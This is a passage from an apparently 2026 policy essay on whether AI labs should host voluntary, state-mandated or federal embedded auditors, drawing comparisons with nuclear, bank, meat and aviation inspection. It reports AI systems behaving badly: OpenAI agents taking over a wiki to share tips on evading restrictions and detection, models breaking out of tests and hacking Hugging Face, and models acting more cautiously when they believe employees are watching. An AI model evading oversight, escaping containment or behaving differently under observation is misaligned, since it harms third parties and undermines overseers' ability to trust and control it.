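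The second argument is that nobody has settled how to do this work. GovAI's paper lists seven choices that anyone designing an embedded assessment must make, and most are still open. Visits could take place when the developer likes, at regular intervals, after an incident or without warning. The public could get a detailed report, a summary, a bare statement that a review occurred or nothing at all. A legislature that fixed these choices in early 2027 would have only a handful of assessments to learn from.

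Early rules can easily go wrong. In his June essay, Amodei explained that Anthropic had earlier favored transparency laws because the form of the risks was still unclear, and detailed legislation might have produced pointless compliance work and missed the real dangers. He also cited the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

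A reasonable rule about how evaluators access models could make their tests less accurate. In August the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they think is talking to them. The effects were small on average, but models were more cautious with people they took for AI company employees, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. An evaluator using an employee's account might therefore see more cautious behavior than other users would. An invited evaluator who noticed this could ask for a different account the same afternoon. If a statute specified employee accounts, the change might require an amendment.

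Still, a law does not have to specify accounts. It could require companies to host auditors and leave the methods to an agency or the auditors. Uncertainty about methods is a good reason to keep a statute short, but experimenting with test methods will not settle whether companies should be free to refuse an auditor. Amodei had changed his mind by June. He wrote that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules, and proposed mandatory third-party testing for models above a certain size.

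Voluntary audits are flexible, but if each company negotiates its own scope and methods with its own evaluator, the public will struggle to tell whether OpenAI is doing better than Google, or whether either has improved since the previous year. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

The third argument is that employees cooperate more readily with auditors their company has invited. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, because they mainly need access to people. A law can force a company to produce documents and make staff available for interviews, but forcing an engineer to mention that something in last week's logs looked strange is much harder.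 Anthropic encourages its employees to say such things to METR. If every remark could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would probably want to sit in on those conversations.

This is partly true, and GovAI lists legal exposure among developers' likely worries about embedded assessments. But friendliness is also a risk. Chiodo worries about auditors who join the staff for drinks on Fridays and then find it hard to criticize their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Auditors mandated by law would face this risk too, since they would also work alongside staff, but a voluntary arrangement adds to it because evaluators need the company's goodwill to stay.

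Anthropic likens its evaluators to the bank examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The daily work is reasonably similar, but banks do not invite their examiners and cannot remove them, and bank employees still talk to them. If anything, the banking example suggests that compulsory oversight can keep some of the benefits of being on site.

Finally, a voluntary accord can apply nationwide. California, New York and Illinois each have their own frontier AI law, and a company would rather build one set of controls than a different one for every state. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards and best practices, which could eventually give every auditor the same things to check.

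For now, however, six companies will each negotiate and sign a separate contract. The accord also leaves state laws in place, so a developer covered by the Illinois law will still need an annual audit. A company that wants one national rule instead of several state ones needs Congress to pass it.

### When a company changes its mind

A good voluntary arrangement should survive a disagreement, and none of these has yet faced a serious one. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argued that METR could not pass such a test because it has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion." METR does lack such authority, but it can still have influence, because Anthropic has told the public, its customers and its prospective investors that outsiders are watching. If METR walked out and explained why, Anthropic's reputation would suffer.

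That threat works best when the company breaks openly with the evaluators. It works less well if the company gradually narrows their access. The company might start a new research project on a separate system and plausibly explain that the project is commercially sensitive. The evaluators may not even hear of the project, in which case they would have nothing to complain about. Companies do sometimes keep incidents quiet. Nolan reported that after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, outside researchers discovered an earlier episode that the company had not disclosed. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to share tips on evading restrictions and detection.

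GovAI recommends that companies and evaluators agree on access rights in advance. Evaluators would get any further information they asked for unless the company had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell them. This would create a record of many refusals that would otherwise go undocumented. Enforcement would still depend on a contract between the evaluators and the company, which controls their access.

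Ending the arrangement altogether would be easier to notice, but the December commitments do little to prevent it. They set a date for hiring an auditor but no minimum term. A company could hire one on December 31, end the arrangement in February and truthfully say that it had met the deadline. METR would lose no fee if Anthropic ended their arrangement, so it is freer to be blunt than an auditor who depended on the company for income.

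SB 53 offers a partial remedy that companies could use now, because it holds large frontier developers to their own safety frameworks. If a company wrote its embedded evaluators into its framework, including their access and a minimum term, California's Attorney General could enforce that commitment. The company could still withdraw the commitment by changing the framework, but it would have to justify a material change publicly. This should be a small burden for any company that intends its commitment to last.

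The circumstances in which the promises were made give some reason to doubt how long they will last. Amodei published his essay in the same week that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Politicians were talking about urgent regulation. Anthropic was also preparing to go public at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion, and IT之家 reported that its investor presentation gave a lot of space to safety. Letting evaluators in was then good for business as well as for safety. If public attention has moved elsewhere two years later and the company has shareholders to satisfy, an unwelcome report about the next model could be very expensive.

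*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top," in which companies copy one another's good practices because researchers and customers reward them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few such conversations. Altman's promise, which came soon after Amodei's, fits this account well.

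The pressure is weaker on companies that can do without public approval. Safe Superintelligence is not among the six signatories and has few customers to disappoint. Microsoft and Amazon have many customers but have not signed either. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, since a handful of companies are racing for market share and investors' money. He notes that Anthropic is winning that race. The leader can tolerate some delay, but a company that is behind will be tempted not to invite auditors.

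There may also be too few good auditors to meet demand. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role that none of its members understands. METR has six people at Anthropic. If all six signatories want a comparable team by the end of December, some will probably have to settle for less experienced people or a much smaller audit. California's plan would face the same shortage and would increase the number of companies that need auditors.

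### Executives who want more than a promise

Some of the people who made the voluntary commitments also want legal requirements. In the September essay, Amodei called on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's step. By November he was proposing federal legislation with five elements, one of which *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as embedded evaluators with "employee-like access." That element would write into law roughly what Anthropic already does.

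Such a law would probably cost Anthropic little and its rivals a good deal, which would be a reason to look closely at the details of any bill that Anthropic drafted. But the law would also take away Anthropic's freedom to change its mind, and a company interested only in good publicity would want to keep that freedom.

Others share Amodei's view. In September 2026, 22 people, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, published a paper asking governments to consider embedding auditors in AI companies. The request is mild, since a government can consider an idea and drop it. But it shows that senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose chief executives have promised evaluators employee-like access, also wanted governments to take up the idea. The White House accord leaves room for this too, since its signatories agreed that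 it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

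## The case for government inspectors

California's recommendations would have people from independent organizations work inside AI companies, but a bill circulating in Congress would give that job to public officials.

The main argument for officials is that they have legal powers. A private auditor who finds that a company has switched off its monitoring during a dangerous test can report it, but a government can order the company to switch the monitoring back on and penalize it for refusing. Officials also don't depend on the company to renew a contract. Gyges complained that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, but no company could revoke the authority of a federal employee whose right to be in the building came from a statute.

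### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19, the day after California's recommendations appeared. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors released a full text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The text is a discussion draft, so they are still collecting comments and have not introduced a bill.

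Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before their release or internal use (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Models would have to meet the government's safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The evaluators would presumably be employees of the Commerce Department, where the bill would place a new regulator.

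The draft would also let the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or how much goes into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Officials could hardly enforce such a limit from outside the company, because they would need the same internal records that AVERI wants auditors to monitor.

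Testing before internal use would close much of the gap that the summer's incidents exposed in SB 53. But it might not have stopped those incidents, because the models broke out while companies were testing them. The rules would also have to cover how anyone, including the government, runs a dangerous test, since federal evaluators could misconfigure a test environment as easily as the outside testers at Anthropic and Meta did.

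The timetable is the bill's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after enactment, but most other measures would start 18 months later. Even if Congress passed the bill on its first day back in January 2027 and the president signed it at once, the evaluators would probably arrive in July 2028, six months after an ordinary California law passed in 2027 could take effect.

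The bill is unlikely to pass quickly. It has one Republican backer. Democrats will control Congress from January, but the bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and so far he has preferred the voluntary accord.

Two rival bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would leave inspections to independent verification organizations, the kind of private body that California's SB 813 provides for. But MONITOR is stricter than the SAFE AI Act in one respect, because a developer would need the government's approval before releasing any advanced model. A government can therefore use private inspectors and still make the final decision about a release.

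Many supporters of binding rules have not taken a side on who should do the inspecting. In a September letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), groups ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies insisted that the government set the safety standards. They also asked for mandatory, independent audits, which officials or private auditors could carry out. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, leaned toward a government role in October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

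None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act and California passed the Assure Act, a developer in San Francisco could have federal evaluators and state-mandated auditors in the same office, asking for many of the same documents.

### The commission California did not create

A proposed California ballot measure, number 25-0034A1, would have created a public inspectorate called the California AI Safety Commission. Its seven appointed members would have needed expertise in a field such as AI safety or corporate governance. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed the measure in January.

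The commission could have investigated and audited companies, issued emergency orders to prevent imminent catastrophic harm and, in limited circumstances, delayed an expansion of a company's AI capabilities. Each company's plan to protect the public would have needed a yearly certificate, which the commission could have changed or revoked. The Legislative Analyst's Office mentions audits and investigations but no inspectors permanently stationed at the companies. The commission would also have certified independent evaluators, so private organizations would probably have done some of the checking.

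The proposal's penalties were far heavier than SB 53's. The commission could have fined a company up to 20 percent of its California revenue for some violations. A company with $1 billion in California sales would have risked a fine of $200 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million. Executives could have owed up to $1 million personally for each knowing violation, and some willful conduct would have carried two to six years in prison.

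The analysts expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which the companies would have covered through fees, assessments and penalties. This is a small sum for an industry that spends billions on a single data center. The analysts also noted that California-based companies might change their research, development or investment decisions, which could affect tax revenues, but they called this uncertain.

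The measure did not become law. An initiative needed at least 546,651 valid signatures to appear on the 2026 ballot, and this one apparently never collected enough. When the Government Operations Agency published its recommendations in November, California still had no AI regulator with its own inspectors.

### How resident inspectors work in other industries

Supporters of federal inspectors rarely claim that the idea is new. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing a team of federal examiners inside companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. The paper bases this proposal on similar arrangements at nuclear plants and large banks, and also cites the Defense Department officials who work inside weapons factories.

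At least two inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) work full time at each operating nuclear plant in the United States. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular plant employees, subject to the usual security and radiation precautions. This access is very close to what Amodei promised METR, except that a plant owner cannot withdraw it. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. The inspectors visit the control room, watch maintenance work and read the problem reports that employees file internally.

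The resident inspectors report to an NRC regional office, and the agency publishes most of their findings. Inspectors do not normally shut down a reactor themselves, but the NRC can order a shutdown. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for two years.

Bank examiners see as much but tell the public far less. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones year-round, and the Federal Reserve also supervises the largest banking groups continuously. By law, the Comptroller's examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their findings go to the agency and to the bank's managers and directors but are otherwise confidential. Publishing a bank's weaknesses could start a run on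 it. Disclosure could also be risky for an AI company, because a thief could use published details of its security flaws.

Bank regulators can halt an unsafe practice, remove executives or limit a bank's growth. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it had repaired its management, and kept the cap in place for seven years. CAISI's proposed power over the growth of AI capabilities would be similar, although capabilities are much harder to measure than a bank's assets.

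Meat inspectors have the most immediate power. A slaughterhouse under federal inspection cannot operate without Department of Agriculture inspectors, who examine every animal before slaughter and every carcass afterward. In plants that only process meat, an inspector comes at least once per shift. Inspectors can enter at any hour and read the plant's safety records. They report violations to the plant's managers and to their own superiors. They can condemn a carcass, stop the line or tag a dirty machine to forbid its use. The plant cannot sell meat without the federal mark of inspection, so withdrawing the inspectors closes it.

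A meat plant needs an inspector's agreement to operate, while a reactor or a bank can keep running until its regulator intervenes. MONITOR's licensing rule would treat the release of an AI model more like the sale of meat. Requiring an inspector to approve every experiment inside a laboratory would be impractical, because thousands may run in a day. It seems more workable to let an inspector suspend a single dangerous test, as a meat inspector can tag a single machine to stop its use.

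All these inspectors have a detailed rulebook, which an AI inspector would lack at first. A nuclear inspector can compare a pump's performance with the plant's license, and a meat inspector knows what a diseased liver looks like. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* accepts that examiners cannot enforce standards that do not exist. It proposes that federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. Six months is quick for work of this kind, and the scale would need frequent revision.

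### What the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank saw

Public inspectors have a mixed record, and some of their worst failures occurred after they had noticed the problem. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on March 10, 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. The Federal Reserve criticized its own supervision in a review published seven weeks later under Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision.

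The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover fully, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. Supervisors saw some of these problems. In late 2021 they made six formal findings about how the bank planned for a shortage of cash, but still rated its cash position satisfactory. They noted weaknesses in its handling of interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but made no formal finding about it until November 2022. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks.

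Barr's review gave several reasons why firmer action came too late. The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and the rules and the supervisory team did not keep pace. Supervisors also spent a long time collecting evidence and consulting one another. They began preparing an enforcement agreement in 2022 and had not delivered it when the bank failed more than seven months later.

Staff told reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before acting. The review attributed the pressure to a policy change at the top of the Federal Reserve after Congress loosened the banking rules in 2018. Randal Quarles, who led supervision during those years, rejected this explanation.

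Silicon Valley Bank was not among the largest banks, which receive the most intensive supervision, so its failure is weaker evidence about resident examiners than about supervisors in general. Wells Fargo is a better test because the Comptroller's examiners worked there permanently. In 2010 they learned of 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the bank's sales targets. The agency's own review found no sign that the examiners had pressed the bank to investigate the cause. The public learned the scale of the problem in 2016, when regulators fined the bank over the millions of accounts its staff might have opened without customers' permission.

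The same thing could happen in an AI laboratory. An official who had received the early signs at OpenAI might also have asked for more evidence, scheduled a meeting and written a memo. Government inspectors would need a rule for when to stop a test that they had not yet proved dangerous.

### When Boeing employees acted for the regulator

The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX failed in a different way, because much of the information never reached any official. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off new flight software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

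The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new aircraft is safe, but the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees took part in this system, and an FAA office of a little over 40 people oversaw them. The employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure.

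The House Transportation Committee's final report, published in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated by mistake. The pilot found the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. An international panel of aviation regulators found that the FAA had not understood the software well enough to assess it independently.

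This is a serious warning about letting companies police themselves under an official title. It applies less directly to California's plan, in which auditors would work for an outside organization, but the ratio of officials to delegates matters there too. If California leaves the inspecting to private auditors, it will need enough experts of its own to understand their reports and notice what is missing.

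The second crash is harder to blame on delegation. Some weeks after the first, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. By then the agency knew about MCAS and had the power to ground the planes. It let them keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash followed in March.

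The FAA, the regulator that had delegated the most, sent more inspectors into Boeing's factories after two disasters and a near miss in January 2024, when a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. It also limited how many of the aircraft Boeing could build each month. Its administrator, Mike Whitaker, told the Senate that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on auditing paperwork.

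These cases do not prove that resident inspection works badly, because official reviews concentrate on disasters rather than on routine successes, such as an inspector noticing a leaking valve that the plant then repairs. No commercial reactor in the United States has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979, when the NRC was still introducing resident inspectors. Plants also changed their training, equipment and management after that accident, so it is hard to say how much the inspectors contributed.

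### Expertise and politics

A public inspectorate would have to compete for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at a little under $200,000, while a leading AI researcher can earn several million dollars a year. Congress could narrow the pay gap, but not close it, by exempting the inspectors' agency from the ordinary pay scale, as it has long done for bank regulators.

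Such work attracts people for reasons besides money. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although it tests models largely by agreement with the companies and cannot order them to do anything. Staff at an American inspectorate with legal access to every large developer would see more of the field than they could at any single company. Government scientists also know things about nuclear and biological weapons that the law forbids them to share with most private auditors, so they may be the only people who can judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is dangerous.

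Government officials are also less independent of the companies they regulate than they seem. The Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the savings banks it regulated, and some lenders could choose their regulator. Washington Mutual, which supplied more than a tenth of the agency's revenue, collapsed in 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the agency soon afterward. An AI inspectorate could avoid this problem if companies could not choose their regulator.

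The government is a customer of the companies it would inspect. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI quickly into military and intelligence work, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*. Officials might hesitate to stop a model that the armed forces were waiting for. They might also be too hard on a company that displeased the administration. Early in 2026 the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. A company in such a dispute would have reason to fear inspectors with full access to its offices and records.

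Elections also change what inspectors do. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The SAFE AI Act would give this center control over the pace of AI research. That same month Trump dismissed a member of the NRC, which Congress had designed to be independent. A future president could keep every federal evaluator at the AI companies but tell the agency to act on fewer of their findings. Private auditors could still publish their findings if the law gave them that right, and a state could act on those findings when the federal government would not.

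## The case against a California mandate

The Assure Act was days old in early December 2026, so the most detailed objections to compulsory auditors come from the earlier debate over SB 813 and AB 1405. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed AB 1405 in a joint letter. They did not reject independent audits in principle, but they wanted auditors to be certified professionals, bound by recognized standards and by confidentiality, and complained that the field of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent." The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the letter at length and partly agrees with it in its July analysis, *SB 813* (2026).

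Investors, federal officials and some developers have raised other objections, and people who want frontier research stopped have nearly the opposite complaint.

### Trade secrets and stolen models

A frontier developer's most valuable property is a file containing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief who copied it could run the model without the company's safeguards. The company's research methods are valuable too, and an engineer could explain some of them, such as a useful training trick, to a competitor in a single conversation.

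The four associations therefore wanted auditors to have a duty to protect trade secrets and other business information unless the law compelled disclosure. xAI raised a similar concern in December 2025, when it sued California over AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law took its trade secrets. A federal judge declined in March to suspend the law while the case continued. An embedded auditor would see far more than a summary of training data, although the public would not.

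GovAI accepts that evaluators working on site pose a greater risk to intellectual property than remote testers, partly because they will come across things they didn't ask to see. It suggests that companies vet evaluators before they arrive, supervise their work, keep them physically away from unrelated projects and limit what they take off site. It also suggests contracts that require a cooling-off period before evaluators join a competitor.

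Anthropic already gives METR's team company equipment. A company that manages an auditor's laptop can record which files the auditor opens, restrict the account to relevant systems and block copying to outside drives. It can also screen a draft report for secrets before it leaves the company. The federal framework that Anthropic proposed in June would forbid evaluators from copying, keeping or disclosing confidential details such as a model's architecture, size or cost. GovAI adds that on-site work has a security advantage over remote testing because the company can use stronger physical controls when it gives outsiders access to its most sensitive systems.

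These measures should protect weights fairly well. An auditor can test a model on the company's own computers without holding a copy, and moving two terabytes out of the building should set off an alarm. Ideas are harder to protect, since auditors will remember what they learn. This matters most if one organization audits several rivals with the same people. Cooling-off periods would help, but California voids most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor, so the legislature might have to write an exception for auditors.

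Secrets can also be stolen through company laptops. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential material about the company's AI chips and software into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Most people with access to a laboratory's secrets are employees, as Ding was. Adding six vetted auditors to a workforce of thousands increases the risk only slightly if they work under the same controls as the staff. The auditors' own organizations may be the larger worry, because they are small and could attract foreign intelligence services if they kept notes on several laboratories in one place.

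Reports sent to the state also need protection. SB 1047 would have exempted sensitive safety documents from California's public records law, according to the California Legislature's digest, and the Assure Act could do the same.

### Cost and delay

Audits also take up employees' time. GovAI warns that embedded assessments may slow or displace other work, and the employees an auditor most needs to question are often the ones fixing safety problems. Ready-made contracts and a company liaison would save some of that time, but a liaison can't explain a monitoring system as well as the engineer who built it.

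AIAIAI.FYI noted that the reporting on the Assure Act included no cost estimates. METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic, in March, was cheap. GovAI reports that one person spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A permanent team would cost much more. If ten auditors and the employees who help them cost $10 million a year, that would be 2 percent of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold and 0.1 percent for one with $10 billion.

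The burden is therefore heaviest on the smallest covered companies, and investors object to this. When Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz complained that it regulated how companies develop AI, and warned that this could squeeze out startups and entrench the largest companies. A few weeks later, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would hurt startups. A threshold for embedded auditors resolves most of these objections, but not the complaint about the November plan's baseline standards, which would apply to AI companies of every size.

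Audit bills that cover more companies have drawn wider opposition. AB 1018, a bill on automated systems that help make important decisions about people, would have required developers to hire third-party auditors by 2030. A group of hospitals, Kaiser Permanente and the health software company Epic Systems argued that it would raise costs and harm patient care, LAist reported. Venture capital firms also opposed it. A hospital software supplier can more credibly claim hardship than OpenAI can, which is a good argument for limiting embedded auditors to a handful of companies.

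Whether auditors delay releases depends mainly on whether a company has to wait for their approval. Auditors who work at the company all year could do most of their checking well before a release, whereas an evaluator who first sees the model two weeks before release may delay it. The state's proposed shutdown power is also narrower than the term "kill switch" suggests. It would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

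Some delay would still occur, and a few weeks can matter when competitors release models every month. But a serious finding ought to cause a delay. OpenAI would have lost little by postponing its hacking tests in July.

### Auditors without settled standards

The trade associations' best objection is that there is no agreed standard for what a safe AI company does. Private auditors would lack one just as government inspectors would, so two competent auditors could audit the same company and reach opposite conclusions.

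SB 813 was supposed to help by creating a commission to write the standards. The July version gave the commission seven members, drawn from business, accounting, academia, civil society, labor and the Attorney General's office. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transportation and every other field in which people use AI. Established standards bodies convene thousands of specialists and often take years to write standards. The Chamber also asked whether the commission's standards would be advisory or in effect binding, and whether the public could comment on them or challenge them in court.

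These were reasonable questions, and the committee suggested additional staff, expert working groups and a link to the state's ordinary rulemaking process. The Chamber's point about breadth applies less strongly to the November plan's embedded auditors. A rule on how to isolate a model during a hacking test, for example, does not require expertise in hospital billing, and the auditors would work at a few companies that build similar products and face similar dangers.

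Supporters point out that a commission can revise standards faster than a legislature can. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised SB 813 for keeping technical requirements out of the statute, where they might become obsolete before they took effect. Anthropic argued in 2024 that prototyping a testing regime was the way to learn what an audit should measure. If California waits for mature standards before allowing audits, the people writing the standards will have little experience to draw on.

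The timetable still supports the opponents' case. The July version of SB 813 gave the state until July 1, 2027 to set up the commission. Xinhua reported that the state has until January 1, 2029 to build its registry of auditors and will not bar unregistered auditors from the work until then. If the Assure Act passes in 2027 and takes effect on the usual date, January 1, 2028, auditors could enter the laboratories six months after the deadline for setting up the commission and a year before anyone has to register.

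A vague standard can do harm if it lets a company advertise that it has passed, because customers and officials who trust a clean report may ask fewer questions than they would if there were no report. Even mature standards do not prevent misplaced trust. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020.

An early version of SB 813 would have made this much worse by letting a developer use a certificate to defeat an injured person's lawsuit before anyone knew whether certification made AI safer. In 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee described that version as an "immunity shield" against claims for personal injury and property damage caused by AI that a designated private body had certified. By July 2026 the bill treated an audit as relevant to such a lawsuit but not conclusive, and required the commission to state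 that publishing a standard did not mean the state endorsed any AI system.

Until good standards exist, auditors could reduce the danger by reporting facts instead of giving a company a passing grade. An auditor needs no theory of AI safety to report that a company ran 40 hacking tests and monitored 12 of them, and readers can judge for themselves whether 12 was enough.

### Fifty sets of rules

The Business Software Alliance, another trade association, opposed both auditing bills because they would create a California system while national and international standards were still developing. TechNet pointed to a pilot program in Connecticut and an Ohio proposal for independent verification organizations, and warned that states could adopt technically incompatible ideas of best practice.

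The frontier laws passed so far overlap more than they conflict. Illinois's SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported, adds an annual audit but otherwise largely mirrors SB 53. The more immediate problem is duplication, with several auditors asking the same engineer for the same logs. The July amendments to SB 813 addressed this by directing the commission to align its work with existing frameworks and to accept audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere if the audits meet California's standards.

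OpenAI would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments, though in September it called California's laws a step in the right direction, according to CIO Dive. Congress has not passed such a requirement.

### Can Washington overrule California?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state laws on frontier AI, and SB 53 remains in force. President Trump has tried to discourage such laws. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous, and threatened some states' broadband funding. But an executive order cannot override a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and a court cannot strike down the Assure Act while it is still a bill.

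Congress has come close several times:

- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.
- That November, Republicans circulated new language to block the enforcement of state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported. It did not become law.
- In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years.
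- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

In exchange, the June draft would have required large developers to hire federally licensed verification organizations twice a year and give them unredacted materials and access to staff. The draft would probably have suspended a California requirement for embedded auditors, but some independent checking would have continued. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group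 thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors wanted uniform national rules on audits and incident reports to avoid differing state regulations. OpenAI endorsed the measure, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Trahan's later revision would leave stronger state laws in place.

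Congress has thus moved away from overriding the states, at least for now. It could move back, because companies would naturally ask for national rules in exchange for accepting strict ones. The organizations that signed the ARI letter anticipated such a bargain and asked the Senate to set a minimum that states could exceed.

### Work done outside California

Trump also complains in his order that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. In the leading case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, even though farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it controls how people outside the state make a product.

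By analogy, California could probably require a company in Texas to host auditors if it wants to sell its frontier models to Californians. But the pork law applied to meat that Californians might buy, and a research prototype may never leave the laboratory. A company could argue that California has no authority to supervise a Texas experiment on a model that nobody will sell in California. The state would answer that a model in such an experiment could break into a Californian company's computers, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's. No court has decided a case quite like this, so it is hard to predict who would win.

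Companies could also challenge a mandate as an unreasonable search. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because owners had no chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker. The legislature could reduce this risk by giving companies a quick way to challenge an auditor's request.

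Developers have also warned that regulation would drive people out of California. In 2024 OpenAI's Jason Kwon told Senator Wiener that SB 1047 could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave. Wiener replied that moving would not exempt companies from the bill, because it applied to those doing business in the state wherever they were based. A laboratory that moved to Texas would still need the Illinois audit.

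Companies do sometimes leave California. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that SpaceX would move its headquarters to Texas after California passed a law about transgender students, although the company kept its large factory near Los Angeles. An AI laboratory would find it harder to move its researchers, since many could join a competitor in San Francisco instead. It might more plausibly move one sensitive project. Much of the computing already happens elsewhere, including at OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, so a mandate limited to buildings in California would be easy to avoid. A mandate that covered a company's development work anywhere would be harder to avoid but more vulnerable in court.

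### Critics who want research slowed or stopped

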